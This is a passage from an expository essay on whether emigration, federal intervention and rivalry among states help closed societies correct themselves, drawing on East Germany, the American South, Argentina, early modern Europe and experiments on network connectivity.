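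Lueders gives two reasons. People who had left could help relatives and friends to follow, and those still at home had seen that defying the authorities could get them a visa. Officials complained in an internal government report that "every permitted exit generates, as a rule, one or two new applicants". If that was right, the authorities could not end the demand to leave by letting applicants go.

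The study is better evidence of a growing wish to leave than of growing protest. Lueders found no clear lasting change in political crimes unrelated to the border. He also found a lasting fall in ordinary crime, which would suggest that the regime had got rid of some troublemakers, but the fall disappears when he measures crime per head, so it may only reflect the smaller population.

### How exit and protest combined

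In the summer of 1989, Hungary began to open its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans on holiday in Hungary crossed to the West. Others crowded into the West German embassy in Prague. In Leipzig, people who wanted to emigrate had begun to demonstrate on Mondays, chanting "We want out". Another group answered "We're staying here". In early September a West Berlin newspaper reported that the two groups were marching separately. Some in the second group meant that they would not abandon a country they disliked, and others meant that the government would not easily get rid of them.

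On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Wall opened a month later.

Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the demonstrations firsthand, pointed out that exit and voice had strengthened each other, whereas Hirschman's theory treated them mainly as rivals. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted the point and revised his account. He argued that emigration had been a private alternative to protest for most of East Germany's history, but that in 1989 the two worked together to bring down the regime.

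The difference lay partly in how people left. A Protestant bishop had lamented that the emigrants of 1984 left in secret. In 1989 they left in crowds, and West German television, which most East Germans could watch, showed them going. People at home could now see how many others had had enough, and the regime's claim to popular support became absurd. The exodus also alarmed people who wanted to stay. Some of them, after keeping quiet for years, began to demand reforms because they feared the country would not otherwise survive.

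Leaving can itself be a form of collective protest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that it is often the only form open to ordinary people under an authoritarian government. The families who occupied an embassy together, for example, were trying to leave and protesting at the same time.

In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, Pfaff (2006) argued that emigration can both encourage and weaken collective action. In his theory, departures signal discontent to those who remain, but they also break up the circles of friends and colleagues through which people organise. Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) had earlier compared East German counties and found that more emigration went with more protest up to a point, and with less beyond it. Hirschman's two theories may therefore apply at different levels of emigration.

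The state's conduct also affected where people protested. The Stasi's district offices had a good deal of autonomy, so some parts of the country had far more political prisoners than others. In *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, Steinert and Dworschak (2022) found that people mobilised earlier in counties with more political imprisonment, after allowing for the number of suspected dissidents under intensive Stasi surveillance. The Stasi's files may have missed some local opposition, which could explain part of the result. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a regime can make itself safe by imprisoning its opponents or sending them abroad.

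East Germany was also an unusually favourable case for exit. West Germany treated East Germans as its own citizens, shared their language and was much richer. Poland or Hungary could have given up communism and remained a nation, but East Germany had little reason to exist apart from its political system, so mass emigration threatened the state itself.

Timing mattered at least as much. Hundreds of thousands of people left East Germany in 1989, as they had in many years of the 1950s. The earlier exodus ended with the Berlin Wall, which the East German government could build because it had Soviet support. By 1989 Gorbachev had withdrawn that support, and Hungary no longer stopped East Germans from leaving. The exodus helped topple the regime, but there is little reason to think it could have done so if the Soviet Union had still backed the government.

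### Who is able to leave?

Few closed societies have a rich neighbour that offers their people citizenship, and most try to control who leaves. Lueders reports, from V-Dem data, that 79 per cent of today's autocracies restrict foreign travel in some way, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. He also cites an estimate that 30 to 45 per cent of autocracies require exit visas. Governments can also stop individuals from leaving. China confiscated the artist Ai Weiwei's passport in 2011 and returned it in 2015.

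A legal right to leave may be of little use. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin made this argument in 2002 about religious and cultural groups within liberal states. Some liberals would let such groups run their own affairs, even if they treat members unequally, as long as members are free to leave. Okin replied that girls often have the most reason to leave and are the least able to. A group may give them little schooling, marry them young and raise them to think of obedience as their purpose. If they leave, they may lose their families and everyone they know.

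Okin added that people who cannot realistically leave cannot threaten to leave either, so they also have less influence inside the group. Her argument applies almost unchanged to whole countries. A farm worker with no savings, no foreign language and three children may have a passport but be unable to use it. Emigration figures therefore understate discontent, especially among the people with the least power. Okin's point also weakens the liberal argument that closed communities should be tolerated because their members could leave.

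People who leave a closed society need somewhere to go. At the Évian conference in 1938, delegates from 32 countries expressed sympathy for Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, but almost all the countries declined to admit many more. The reopening equation assumes that help increases with the number of open societies, which is false if each one hopes that another will take the refugees.

People in exile are not always safe from the government they left. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 in their country's consulate in Istanbul, after he had moved to the United States and criticised the Saudi government in print. Many regimes use the easier method of threatening an exile's relatives at home. This works best against emigrants who still have close ties to the country, who are also the ones best placed to influence it.

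### What emigrants change at home

The broadest evidence on emigration and political change comes from comparisons between countries. Frédéric Docquier and colleagues (2016) found that, in a large sample of developing countries, those with higher emigration rates tended to become more democratic. Where the emigrants go seems to matter too. Antonio Spilimbergo (2009) found that foreign-educated students were associated with more democracy at home only if they had studied in democratic countries.

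Large numbers of Moldovans began to emigrate in the late 1990s, some to Western Europe and others to Russia. Toman Barsbai and colleagues (2017) compared their home communities and found that emigration to the West reduced support for the governing Communist Party, whereas emigration to Russia did not. The party lost power in 2009. Both kinds of community had lost people, so the difference probably came from what emigrants learned abroad and passed on to friends and relatives. But Moldova already had elections that its government could lose, so the emigrants changed how people at home used an existing means of correction.

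Dictators seem to know that emigration to some countries threatens them more than emigration to others. Michael Miller and Margaret Peters (2020) used half a century of migration data to estimate how many people would be expected to leave each country, and for where, given its geography and economy. They used expected emigration because a government's own policies influence the actual figures. Autocracies whose emigrants would mostly go to democracies were more likely to become democratic, and their rulers tended to restrict emigration in response. Autocracies with a large expected flow of economic migrants tended to last longer and to allow freer emigration. The money emigrants send home can make life under a dictatorship easier and help finance the regime.

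The option of leaving can also weaken a protest movement before anyone has left. Emily Sellars (2019) argues that people are less willing to join a risky movement if they have an attractive alternative abroad, and that this discourages others, who expect fewer people to join them.

Sweden's experience points the other way. Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz (2019) studied the mass emigration to the United States that followed severe frosts in the 1860s. Districts that lost more people later had more union members, more strikes and more votes for the left, most likely because workers who could go to America had less to fear from their employers. But Swedish workers could organise, and their employers needed them. A closed state can ban unions, and one that lives on oil revenue may lose little if its workers leave.

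The evidence that emigration helps a society correct itself is therefore strongest for countries that were not fully closed, where it strengthened people who could still vote, strike or organise. Even East Germany, a favourable case, suggests that emigration can force a closed society to change only under demanding conditions. The rulers have to need the people who are leaving and be unable to stop them without consequences they would find unacceptable. Enough angry people also have to stay behind, and they have to be able to see that others share their anger.

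Leaving can rescue people without changing the society they leave. A person who reaches a country willing to protect her has escaped even if the regime survives, and this alone is a strong reason for open societies to admit refugees. But emigration may strengthen a government that controls who leaves and when. In 1980, after thousands of Cubans had crowded into the Peruvian embassy in Havana, Fidel Castro opened the port of Mariel to anyone who wanted to leave. About 125,000 people sailed to Florida within six months, and Castro ruled for another quarter of a century.

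## Do federations correct member states that close themselves?

Unlike most closed countries, a closed member of a federation may face an outside government with a legal right to intervene. A federation is a state that divides power between a central government and self-governing members. A Cuban who sailed to Florida in 1980 might later vote there, but no election in Florida could remove an official in Havana. A Black farm worker who moved from Mississippi to Chicago in 1940, however, stayed within one federation, and voters in Chicago helped to elect a Congress with authority over Mississippi.

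### Three arguments for federalism

James Madison wrote *The Federalist 51* in 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. In a single republic, he argued, the people hand all their power to one government and rely on its branches to restrain one another. Americans would divide that power between the states and the national government, then divide each share among separate branches. Madison called this a "double security", because the state and national governments would control each other while each controlled itself.

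Madison thought the states were more prone to majority oppression than the union, because a majority with a common interest forms more easily in a small place. A large republic, he argued, contains so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would seldom hold together. He predicted that if Rhode Island left the union, its factions would misrule it so badly that they would soon call for a power independent of the people.

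In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. It held that a state cannot justify infringing a constitutional liberty by calling the law an experiment. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He valued the states' ability to try out new policies, which the national court was restricting in this case, and wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" for them "without risk to the rest of the country".

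The political scientist Barry Weingast was concerned with property. A government strong enough to protect markets is also strong enough to confiscate wealth, and Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that federalism had restrained governments in eighteenth-century England, the United States and reform-era China. His "market-preserving federalism" has five conditions:

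- At least two levels of government rule the same people, each with its own defined powers.
- Each level's autonomy rests on something firmer than the centre's goodwill.
- The lower governments have the main responsibility for regulating their economies.
- They share a common market and cannot put up trade barriers against each other.
- They have to live within their means, without printing money or borrowing without limit.

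The five conditions do not include elections or a free press. China's growth under one-party rule suggests that a federal structure can help protect investors even when citizens have no lawful way to remove their rulers. The one-party states of the American South also came close to meeting all five.

### Do states experiment and learn from each other?

A state can copy the results of its neighbours' policy experiments instead of running its own, a problem Brandeis did not mention. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two states that face this temptation. Each chooses a type of policy, such as a more or less redistributive health reform, and decides whether to spend resources trying to make it work. After seeing both results, each adopts one of the two policies.

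Suppose trying out a policy costs 0.3 and succeeds half the time, and a successful policy is worth 1 to each state that adopts it. A state on its own would try, because its expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. But if a neighbour with identical preferences is already trying, a second attempt helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. The second state's expected gain is then 0.25, less than the cost, so it waits. The second attempt would still have been worth making for the two states together, because both could have used the result, for a joint expected gain of 0.5.

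States with different preferences have less reason to wait, because a copied policy suits them less well. In the model, each state exploits this by moving its own experiment away from what the neighbour wants, until the neighbour finds it worthwhile to run one too. Let *h* be the distance between the two states' ideal policies, *d* the distance each moves outward, *k* the cost of an attempt and *p* its chance of success. If a state's dissatisfaction with a policy is half the square of the policy's distance from its ideal, each moves until

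(*h* + *d*)²/2 − *d*²/2 = (*k* − *p*(1 − *p*))/*p*²

The left side is how much worse the neighbour's policy suits a state than its own does. The right side is the smallest difference that makes a separate attempt worthwhile, 0.2 with the figures above. If the ideals are 0.5 apart, each state moves 0.15 outward and the experiments end up 0.8 apart. Both states would do better if they agreed to experiment closer together, but neither could count on the other to keep the agreement. As a result, other states learn less from the experiments than they could.

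Callander and Harstad considered whether a central government could help by later imposing one policy on every state. States would then compete to have their own policy chosen, which can increase experimentation. In the version with many states, this never helps if there are at least 1/*p* of them, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With fifty states, it could help only if *p* were below 2 per cent. In the model, it works better for states that copy a policy to pay the state that invented it, and the right payment can produce the best possible outcome without imposing one policy on all of them.

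States copy one another, and success affects which states they copy. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied the Children's Health Insurance Program, under which American states use largely federal money to insure children in low-income families. For each year from 1998 to 2001, he examined every pair of states, treating each state in turn as the possible copier of the other. *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister, 2008) explains that he counted a case as imitation when one state adopted a feature, such as an income limit or a waiting period, that the other had the year before.

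States were more likely to imitate those that had raised the share of needy children with insurance while keeping costs low. They also tended to follow states with similar politics, populations and budgets. Evidence of success mattered more for changes that cut costs than for those that raised them, and more to legislatures than to administrative agencies. Volden could observe only that one state's policy had come to resemble another's, not whether the state had copied it, but the link with success is hard to explain if states were ignoring each other's results.

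The programme was a favourable test because the states broadly shared its aim and the centre paid most of the cost. Politicians may draw other lessons from their neighbours, and Gilardi (2016) notes that they sometimes imitate a policy because those who enacted it elsewhere won re-election.

Party loyalty now also seems to interfere with states learning from one another. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traces 602 state laws from the 1950s to the 2010s. Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law was whether nearby states had adopted it, but since then it has been whether states controlled by the same party had adopted it.

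A recent expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, shows the change. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90 per cent afterwards. Republican-leaning states still adopted it later or not at all, although a larger share of their people stood to benefit. When the original Medicaid began in 1966, a state's political leaning did not predict how soon it joined. DellaVigna and Kim could not measure how well most of the laws worked, so they cannot show how often states rejected laws that had succeeded elsewhere. But fifty states that follow two national parties are much less independent of one another than fifty separate societies would be.

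### How the American South closed and reopened

A state government that wants better health insurance has a reason to learn from its neighbours, but one that stays in power by stopping people from voting does not regard their exclusion as a mistake. In the 1890s, conservative Democrats in the eleven states of the former Confederacy founded what Mickey (2015), in *Paths Out of Dixie*, calls authoritarian enclaves within a federal democracy. They shrank the electorate, harassed opposition parties and used violence to maintain white supremacy and a supply of cheap farm labour. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Many poor white people also lost the vote.

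The example of freer states did little to stop Southern states from disenfranchising Black voters. Southern politicians sat in Congress beside colleagues from states where Black men voted, and they knew how elections worked there. State experimentation was more effective at spreading restrictions on voting. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 combined a poll tax with a literacy test that officials could apply as they pleased. South Carolina, Louisiana and other Southern states adopted similar devices over the next two decades, having seen that they worked and that the national government did not intervene.

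Black Southerners could leave, and between about 1910 and 1970 some six million did, in the Great Migration. Employers who depended on their labour tried to keep them. Georgia had already imposed a heavy tax on agents who recruited workers for jobs elsewhere, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1900. But losing workers did not reliably bring concessions. Many Black families left the counties that the Mississippi River flooded in 1927, and Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu (2014) found that landowners there mechanised faster than those in similar counties that had not flooded.

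Black migrants had more political influence in the places they moved to. Álvaro Calderón, Vasiliki Fouka and Marco Tabellini (2023) compared Northern and Western counties between 1940 and 1970, using earlier settlement patterns to predict where migrants would go so that local politics would not distort the results. In counties that received more Black migrants, support for the Democratic Party rose and people organised more civil rights protests. Some white voters also changed their views, possibly because Northern newspapers began to report more of the lynchings in the South. Members of Congress from these areas became more willing to support civil rights bills.

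National courts at first accepted the enclaves. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a Black man from Alabama asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register him and thousands of others to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that when a state commits a great political wrong, relief has to come from the state's people or from the political branches of the national government. The people denied registration could not use the first remedy because they could not vote.

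The court changed course in 1944, when it abolished the whites-only Democratic primary. In a one-party state, the primary decided who governed. The share of Black adults in the South who were registered to vote rose from about 3 per cent in 1940 to about 20 per cent in 1952. But the court achieved much less when it declared segregated schools unconstitutional, a ruling that required local officials to dismantle an entire system. Gerald Rosenberg pointed out in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that ten years later, only about 1.2 per cent of Black children in the South attended school with any white children.

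In 1964 Congress allowed the government to withhold federal money from segregated schools, and a year later it greatly increased the amount they stood to lose. The share of Black children in the South who attended school with white children reached 32 per cent by 1968 and 91 per cent by 1972. Tougher court orders account for some of the later rise, but courts had far more effect once Congress and federal officials backed them.

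Congress had taken decades to act because the enclaves were powerful inside it. Their politicians rarely lost elections, so they built up seniority and chaired the main committees. In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt refused to back a bill against lynching, telling Black leaders that if he did, Southern legislators would "block every bill I ask Congress to pass" (Gibson 2005, *Boundary Control*).

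By the mid-1960s the enclaves could no longer block such bills. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests, allowed federal officials to register voters, and required certain states to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent in roughly two years.

Black Southerners had done much to bring this about. They filed the lawsuits, ran registration drives at the risk of their lives, and staged protests that forced national politicians to take sides. Mickey describes these insurgents as both inspiring federal action and making use of it. Local activists had been fighting the enclaves for decades but had not been able to defeat them without help from the centre.

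State rulers could still affect how the end came. When James Meredith enrolled as the first Black student at the University of Mississippi in 1962, a mob of about 2,000 attacked the federal marshals protecting him. Two people died, and the government sent 31,000 troops. Four months later, officials in South Carolina prevented a similar riot at Clemson College, and President John F. Kennedy discussed doubling the state's defence contracts. Mickey attributes such differences to how united each state's rulers were and how well they controlled their own party and officials. South Carolina's leaders gave way in an orderly way and kept more control over the pace of change than Mississippi's leaders, whose defiance brought the outside intervention they most wanted to avoid.

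### How local rulers keep the centre out

Gibson found similar enclaves in newer democracies. His explanation builds on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's observation that the stronger side in a fight wants to keep it private, while the weaker side gains by drawing in others. A provincial strongman therefore tries to keep every conflict local, which Gibson calls boundary control, while his opponents try to make it national. The strongman fills the province's courts and legislature with loyalists, gains influence in the capital by delivering votes there, and tries to control every channel between the province and the capital, including federal money.

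Carlos Juárez first became governor of the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero in 1949. Rural districts with about 30 per cent of the population held more than 70 per cent of the seats in the provincial legislature, so in 2002 his party won 71 per cent of the seats with 38 per cent of the vote. His intelligence service kept over 40,000 secret files in a province of 800,000 people. When the largest local newspaper reprinted critical articles from the national press, his followers filed hundreds of lawsuits against it, and the paper stopped the reprints.

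Argentina's president could take over a province, but this did not help while he had no wish to change anything. After a riot in 1993, Carlos Menem sent in federal administrators to restore order. The province gave Menem large majorities, and Juárez was soon back in charge.

In 2003 the murder of two young women, which investigators linked to members of the provincial elite, led to mass marches. The local bishop took up the case with the national justice minister. The new president, Néstor Kirchner, also had a political motive, because Juárez had been close to his rivals. In April 2004 he removed the provincial government, then headed by Juárez's wife. The administrator he appointed said openly that the next governor should come from the president's side. But the federal officials held a clean election, and voters chose an opposition mayor as governor.

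A more democratic centre can even strengthen a local autocrat. In Mexico, Vicente Fox's victory in the 2000 presidential election ended seven decades of rule by one party, the PRI. It also freed José Murat, the PRI governor of Oaxaca, from supervision by party rivals who had held national office. Fox needed the governors' cooperation and left them alone. Over about five years, Murat suspended or removed the authorities in 140 of the state's 570 municipalities, 48 of them under opposition control. National opposition leaders then made their reluctant local branches unite behind one candidate for governor, who narrowly lost in 2004 amid reports of fraud and won in 2010.

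### When the centre closes its members

Reopening the South and Santiago del Estero took a central government with the legal authority and the force to overrule a member state. A government with those powers could also use them against a member that was still open. Madison saw a related danger in hereditary rulers, whose power is independent of society. He wrote that such a power might protect a minority, but might also side with an unjust majority or turn on both. He trusted the American central government because the people would choose it, but that gives member states no protection if the central government closes first.

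Germany's Weimar constitution let the president use armed force against a state that neglected its legal duties, and gave him wide emergency powers. In 1923 President Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat who was trying to defend the republic, used these powers to remove a government in Saxony that included Communists. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen, citing street violence, persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to use the same powers to take over Prussia, where about three-fifths of Germans lived. Social Democrats led Prussia's caretaker government. A constitutional court later ruled against parts of the takeover but left Papen's officials in control.

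When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry, and with it the largest police force in the country. In March the national government sent commissioners to seize the states that the Nazis did not yet run. A law of January 1934 abolished the state parliaments.

Defenders of federalism reply that a well-built federation gives its members the means to resist the centre. The political theorist Jacob Levy argued in *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007) that people's attachment to their province is one such means. Real federations often have a few large provinces with their own languages or histories, rather than the many small, interchangeable units that economic arguments such as Tiebout's seem to favour. Levy thought this was an advantage, because citizens loyal to a province will rally behind it when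 the centre encroaches. Written limits on central power and taxes that provinces collect themselves can help make that resistance effective.

Weimar Germany was weak on most of these points. The states had a chamber in the national legislature, but emergency decrees bypassed it. A tax reform in 1919 and 1920 had left them dependent on money from Berlin. Local loyalty was strong in Bavaria, where the leader of the governing party had threatened to arrest any national commissioner at the border. Yet the Bavarian government gave way within a day on 9 March 1933, when Nazi stormtroopers were in the streets of Munich and the army refused to intervene. Prussia, the one state large enough to help Bavaria, had already fallen.

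The same defences can also protect a closed state from an open centre. Southern rulers appealed to local loyalty and states' rights for decades, and used their seats in Congress to block federal intervention. Levy's argument is therefore strongest where the member states are at least as open as the centre.

A federation can reduce this conflict by limiting what the centre may do to a member. Argentine and German presidents could replace a whole state government. The Voting Rights Act let federal officials register voters and block discriminatory rules, but not appoint a governor, so it would have been of little use for closing an open state. Limited powers still work only if the centre is willing to use them. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 banned racial discrimination in voting and authorised Congress to enforce the ban, twenty years before Mississippi wrote its new constitution.

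## Did rivalry among states keep inquiry open in the past?

No central government can stop a sovereign state from silencing its critics, but a writer banned by one ruler may find a printer under another. Many historians think this helps explain why modern science and industry began in Europe, which no ruler has united since the fall of Rome. If they are right, European history supports the survival claim, because inquiry stayed open somewhere on the continent even though few of its states were reliably open.

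### The case for a divided Europe

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), argued that nothing helps learning more than a number of neighbouring, independent states that trade and deal with one another. These states try to outdo each other, but he thought it mattered more that small territories limit both power and authority. People in a small state soon learn of any oppression, while the government of a large country can oppress one distant region at a time without the others hearing of it.

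Hume used "authority" to mean reputation, which he thought could stop people from thinking for themselves as effectively as force. Rival nations don't like to take their opinions from each other, so at least one of them is likely to resist a fashionable error. The French had embraced Descartes's philosophy, but other nations found its weak points. Newton's severest critics were also foreigners. China, by contrast, was one vast empire with one language and one law, where nobody dared to dispute what earlier generations had accepted from Confucius.

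The Newtonian case turned out much as Hume hoped. Newton had predicted that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles, but French astronomers' measurements suggested the opposite. In the 1730s the French Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to settle the matter, and the Lapland party's results supported Newton.

Hume was mainly interested in foreign critics, while later historians have paid more attention to refuge abroad. Eric Jones, in *The European Miracle* (1981), described the system of states as a kind of insurance against stagnation, since no ruler could halt change in all of them. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr described a market for ideas in which thinkers could seek patrons in several countries. Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), argued that Europe owed its later development to the failure of every attempt to rebuild the Roman Empire.

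In the proposed mechanism, a ruler suppresses a thinker or a technique, but the thinker, or at least the manuscript, reaches another country whose ruler hopes to gain money or prestige from it. The first ruler must then relent or fall behind. Columbus, for instance, could turn to Spain after the king of Portugal refused him, whereas Chinese admirals had no other court to ask when the Ming court stopped sending out its great fleets in the 1430s. But an idea can survive abroad while the first ruler continues to suppress it, and then the society that suppressed it is not corrected.

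### Galileo's last book

In 1633 the Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo of suspected heresy for defending the view that the Earth moves. It confined him for the rest of his life, mostly to his house near Florence, and forbade printers to publish any of his works, old or new. He went on to finish *Two New Sciences*, his most important book on physics, which covers the strength of materials and the motion of falling bodies.

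Italy had several independent states, and Venice had a long record of defying the pope. But when a friend of Galileo's asked about printing *Two New Sciences* there, he learned that the Venetian inquisitor had the same orders as the other inquisitors. The Dutch printer Louis Elzevir published the book in 1638 in Leiden, where the Inquisition had no power. Galileo pretended this had happened without his knowledge. About fifty copies reached Rome's bookshops early the next year and soon sold out.

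The book escaped censorship, but Galileo died under house arrest in 1642, and the Church kept his earlier *Dialogue* on its list of forbidden books until 1835. Italy's internal borders had done little to protect him because the Church had authority across them. Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix (2023) estimated that Church censorship lowered the average output of Italian scholars by about 30 per cent on a logarithmic measure, with about half of the loss coming from talented people choosing safer subjects.

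The Inquisition could deter writers even in countries where its officers had no power. Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic when he heard of Galileo's conviction. He was unlikely to be arrested there, but he wanted the Church to accept his philosophy, so he withheld a nearly finished book that also claimed the Earth moves.

Rulers lost techniques to rival states in the same way as they lost books. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict that had let French Protestants worship, and more than 150,000 of them left, although the law forbade it. Within weeks the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia was offering them tax exemptions and other privileges. Erik Hornung (2014) found that more than a century later, textile workshops were more productive in the Prussian towns that had taken in more of these refugees. Rivalry preserved the skills that Louis drove out, but France did not restore civil rights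 to its Protestants until 1787, so any pressure that rivalry put on his successors took about a century to work.

### Why nobody united Europe

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) uses an economic model to explain why Europe stayed divided, based on the direction of military threats. China's main threat came from the nomads of the northern steppe, whose cavalry could outmanoeuvre Chinese armies and retreat into grassland with no towns to capture. In the model, a severe threat from one side favours an empire, because small states cannot afford the defence. Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies from several directions, and a single distant capital was badly placed to deal with them all.

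Ko and his co-authors tested the idea on about two thousand years of Chinese records. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability that China was united. China suffered an average of 2.5 such attacks per decade. Nomads may have chosen to attack when China was weak and divided, but the result holds in a version of the analysis that allows attacks and unity to affect each other.

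The biologist and geographer Jared Diamond had instead argued that mountains, forests and an indented coast divided Europe into separate states. Critics replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. About a third of China's traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with 6 per cent of Europe.

Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested Diamond's explanation by simulation. They divided the world into hexagons, made each one an independent state in 1000 BC, and ran the simulation to AD 1500 in five-year steps. In the model, wars are more frequent where the land is productive, and states with more resources tend to win. Mountains, seas and extreme temperatures make conquest harder, and border regions sometimes break away.

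The simulations of Europe and China measured unity by squaring each state's share of the territory and adding up the squares. The result is 1 for a single empire and 0.2 for five equal states. Over 30 runs, China's average approached 1 by the end, while Europe's stayed around 0.2. China still united first when the physical obstacles were removed but the differences in farmland were kept. The results barely changed when all farmland was made equally productive but the obstacles were kept. The two regions united at a similar pace only when both the obstacles and the farmland differences were removed. The position of Europe's mountains matters more than their total extent, because the Alps and Pyrenees separate its main regions, while the great plain of northern China is unbroken.

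If geography and invaders kept Europe divided, free inquiry is less likely to have caused the division, which helps the wider argument. But neither study measured freedom of inquiry, so they cannot show that division protected it.

### Division without progress, and progress without division

By the count Ko and colleagues use, Europe had 61 states in AD 900 and 114 in 1300, long before the Scientific Revolution. In the ninth century the leading centre of science was Baghdad, where the caliphs of a large empire paid for translations of Greek mathematics, medicine and philosophy. Chinese printers used movable type in the eleventh century, four hundred years before Gutenberg, when the Song dynasty ruled most of China but had powerful rivals to the north. Southeast Asia had many small states but no comparable breakthrough. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that its states were too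 small and fragile, and that Europe benefited from having medium-sized ones.

Some of the best evidence for the thesis comes from China. In the centuries before 221 BC, when rival kingdoms were at war, Confucius, Mencius and the founders of competing schools travelled from court to court in search of a ruler who would listen. The state of Qin then conquered the other kingdoms, and according to the traditional account, its emperor ordered officials to burn most of the philosophers' books. A single government ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Comparing its united and divided periods would be a fairer test than comparing China with Europe, which differed from China in many other ways.

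Hume wrote that because few people in any country pursue the sciences, chance has a great influence on where they flourish, and historians can easily point to causes that never existed.

Rivalry also harmed people. In 1750 European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person in taxes, almost five times as much as China's, and spent much of it on war. China's wars were rarer but often deadlier. By rough estimates, China had five wars before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, mostly through hunger and disease, while Europe had two. China lost about 30 million people, a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, when the Mongols conquered it. Europe's many defenders made it less likely that one invasion would ruin the whole continent, but its people lived with heavier taxes and more frequent wars.

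War also favored militarily strong states, whether or not they were open. The economic historian Philip Hoffman describes early modern Europe as a tournament that eliminated states unable to compete. Poland-Lithuania was one of them. In 1573 its nobles guaranteed religious peace while much of Europe was fighting over religion. Its parliament later became almost useless because any member could veto all of a session's legislation. In May 1791 the parliament adopted a constitution that abolished the veto, a rare case of a state lawfully repairing its own procedures. Russia invaded a year later, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

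### A shared network of scholars

Mokyr thinks political division was not enough to keep inquiry open. Europe's scholars also belonged to a network they called the Republic of Letters. They wrote to one another in Latin and later in French, exchanged books and results, and judged each other's work. A scholar in a small state could therefore reach readers across the continent, and a reputation abroad could attract a patron at home. Without the network, ideas that spread beyond one country might have reached only its neighbors.

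Galileo's books depended on friends abroad as well as on foreign printers. While he was under house arrest, these friends arranged a Latin translation of the banned *Dialogue*, which appeared in Strasbourg in 1635 and could reach scholars who knew no Italian.

The rivalry among states that protected scholars could also endanger their network. Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, corresponded with researchers all over Europe. In 1667, during a war with the Dutch, the English government became suspicious of his letters and imprisoned him in the Tower of London for about two months.

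Mokyr's condition could explain why medieval Europe and Southeast Asia achieved less, but it also leaves fewer cases to test. The obvious ones are classical Greece and China before 221 BC, because in each, scholars in rival states shared a written language. Both were remarkably inventive, which fits his argument, but historians chose these examples because they already knew that.

### How much contact is best?

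An experiment can vary contact while holding almost everything else constant. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had people combine ingredients on a computer to make a remedy for a virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, the participants were 144 students in groups of six. Each had 72 attempts. Good combinations gave players new ingredients along one of two paths, A and B, and each step led to better remedies further along the same path. To go beyond the third step, a group had to combine the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

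In half of the groups, each player saw after every attempt what the other five had made. The other groups worked as three pairs, and from the 36th attempt players occasionally visited another pair. The fully connected groups did better at first, but their players quickly copied whoever was ahead, which usually put the whole group on one path. On average, these groups had found their best remedy after only 35 attempts. None of the twelve fully connected groups reached the third ingredient on both paths. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined the two ingredients.

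Separation did not always produce variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path. In the other two groups, pairs started on different paths, but after a visit the less successful pairs copied the more successful ones. If the pairs had met later, they might have had more to combine.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman found a related danger among scientists who share their results too quickly. In his example, four doctors put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each uses the treatment she thinks is more likely to be better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but each of them gets a mildly discouraging result, with a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is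 worse.

By Bayes's rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The most optimistic doctor starts with odds of about 1.94 to 1. Her own result alone would lower them to 1.29, a probability of 56 per cent, and she would try again. When she also learns of her colleague's result, the odds fall to 0.86, or 46 per cent, and she gives up. With the others also below 50 per cent, nobody tests the new treatment again, so the mistake goes undiscovered.

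Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten scientists, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Scientists who heard only from their two neighbours in a circle settled on the better treatment more often than those who heard from everyone, but took much longer.

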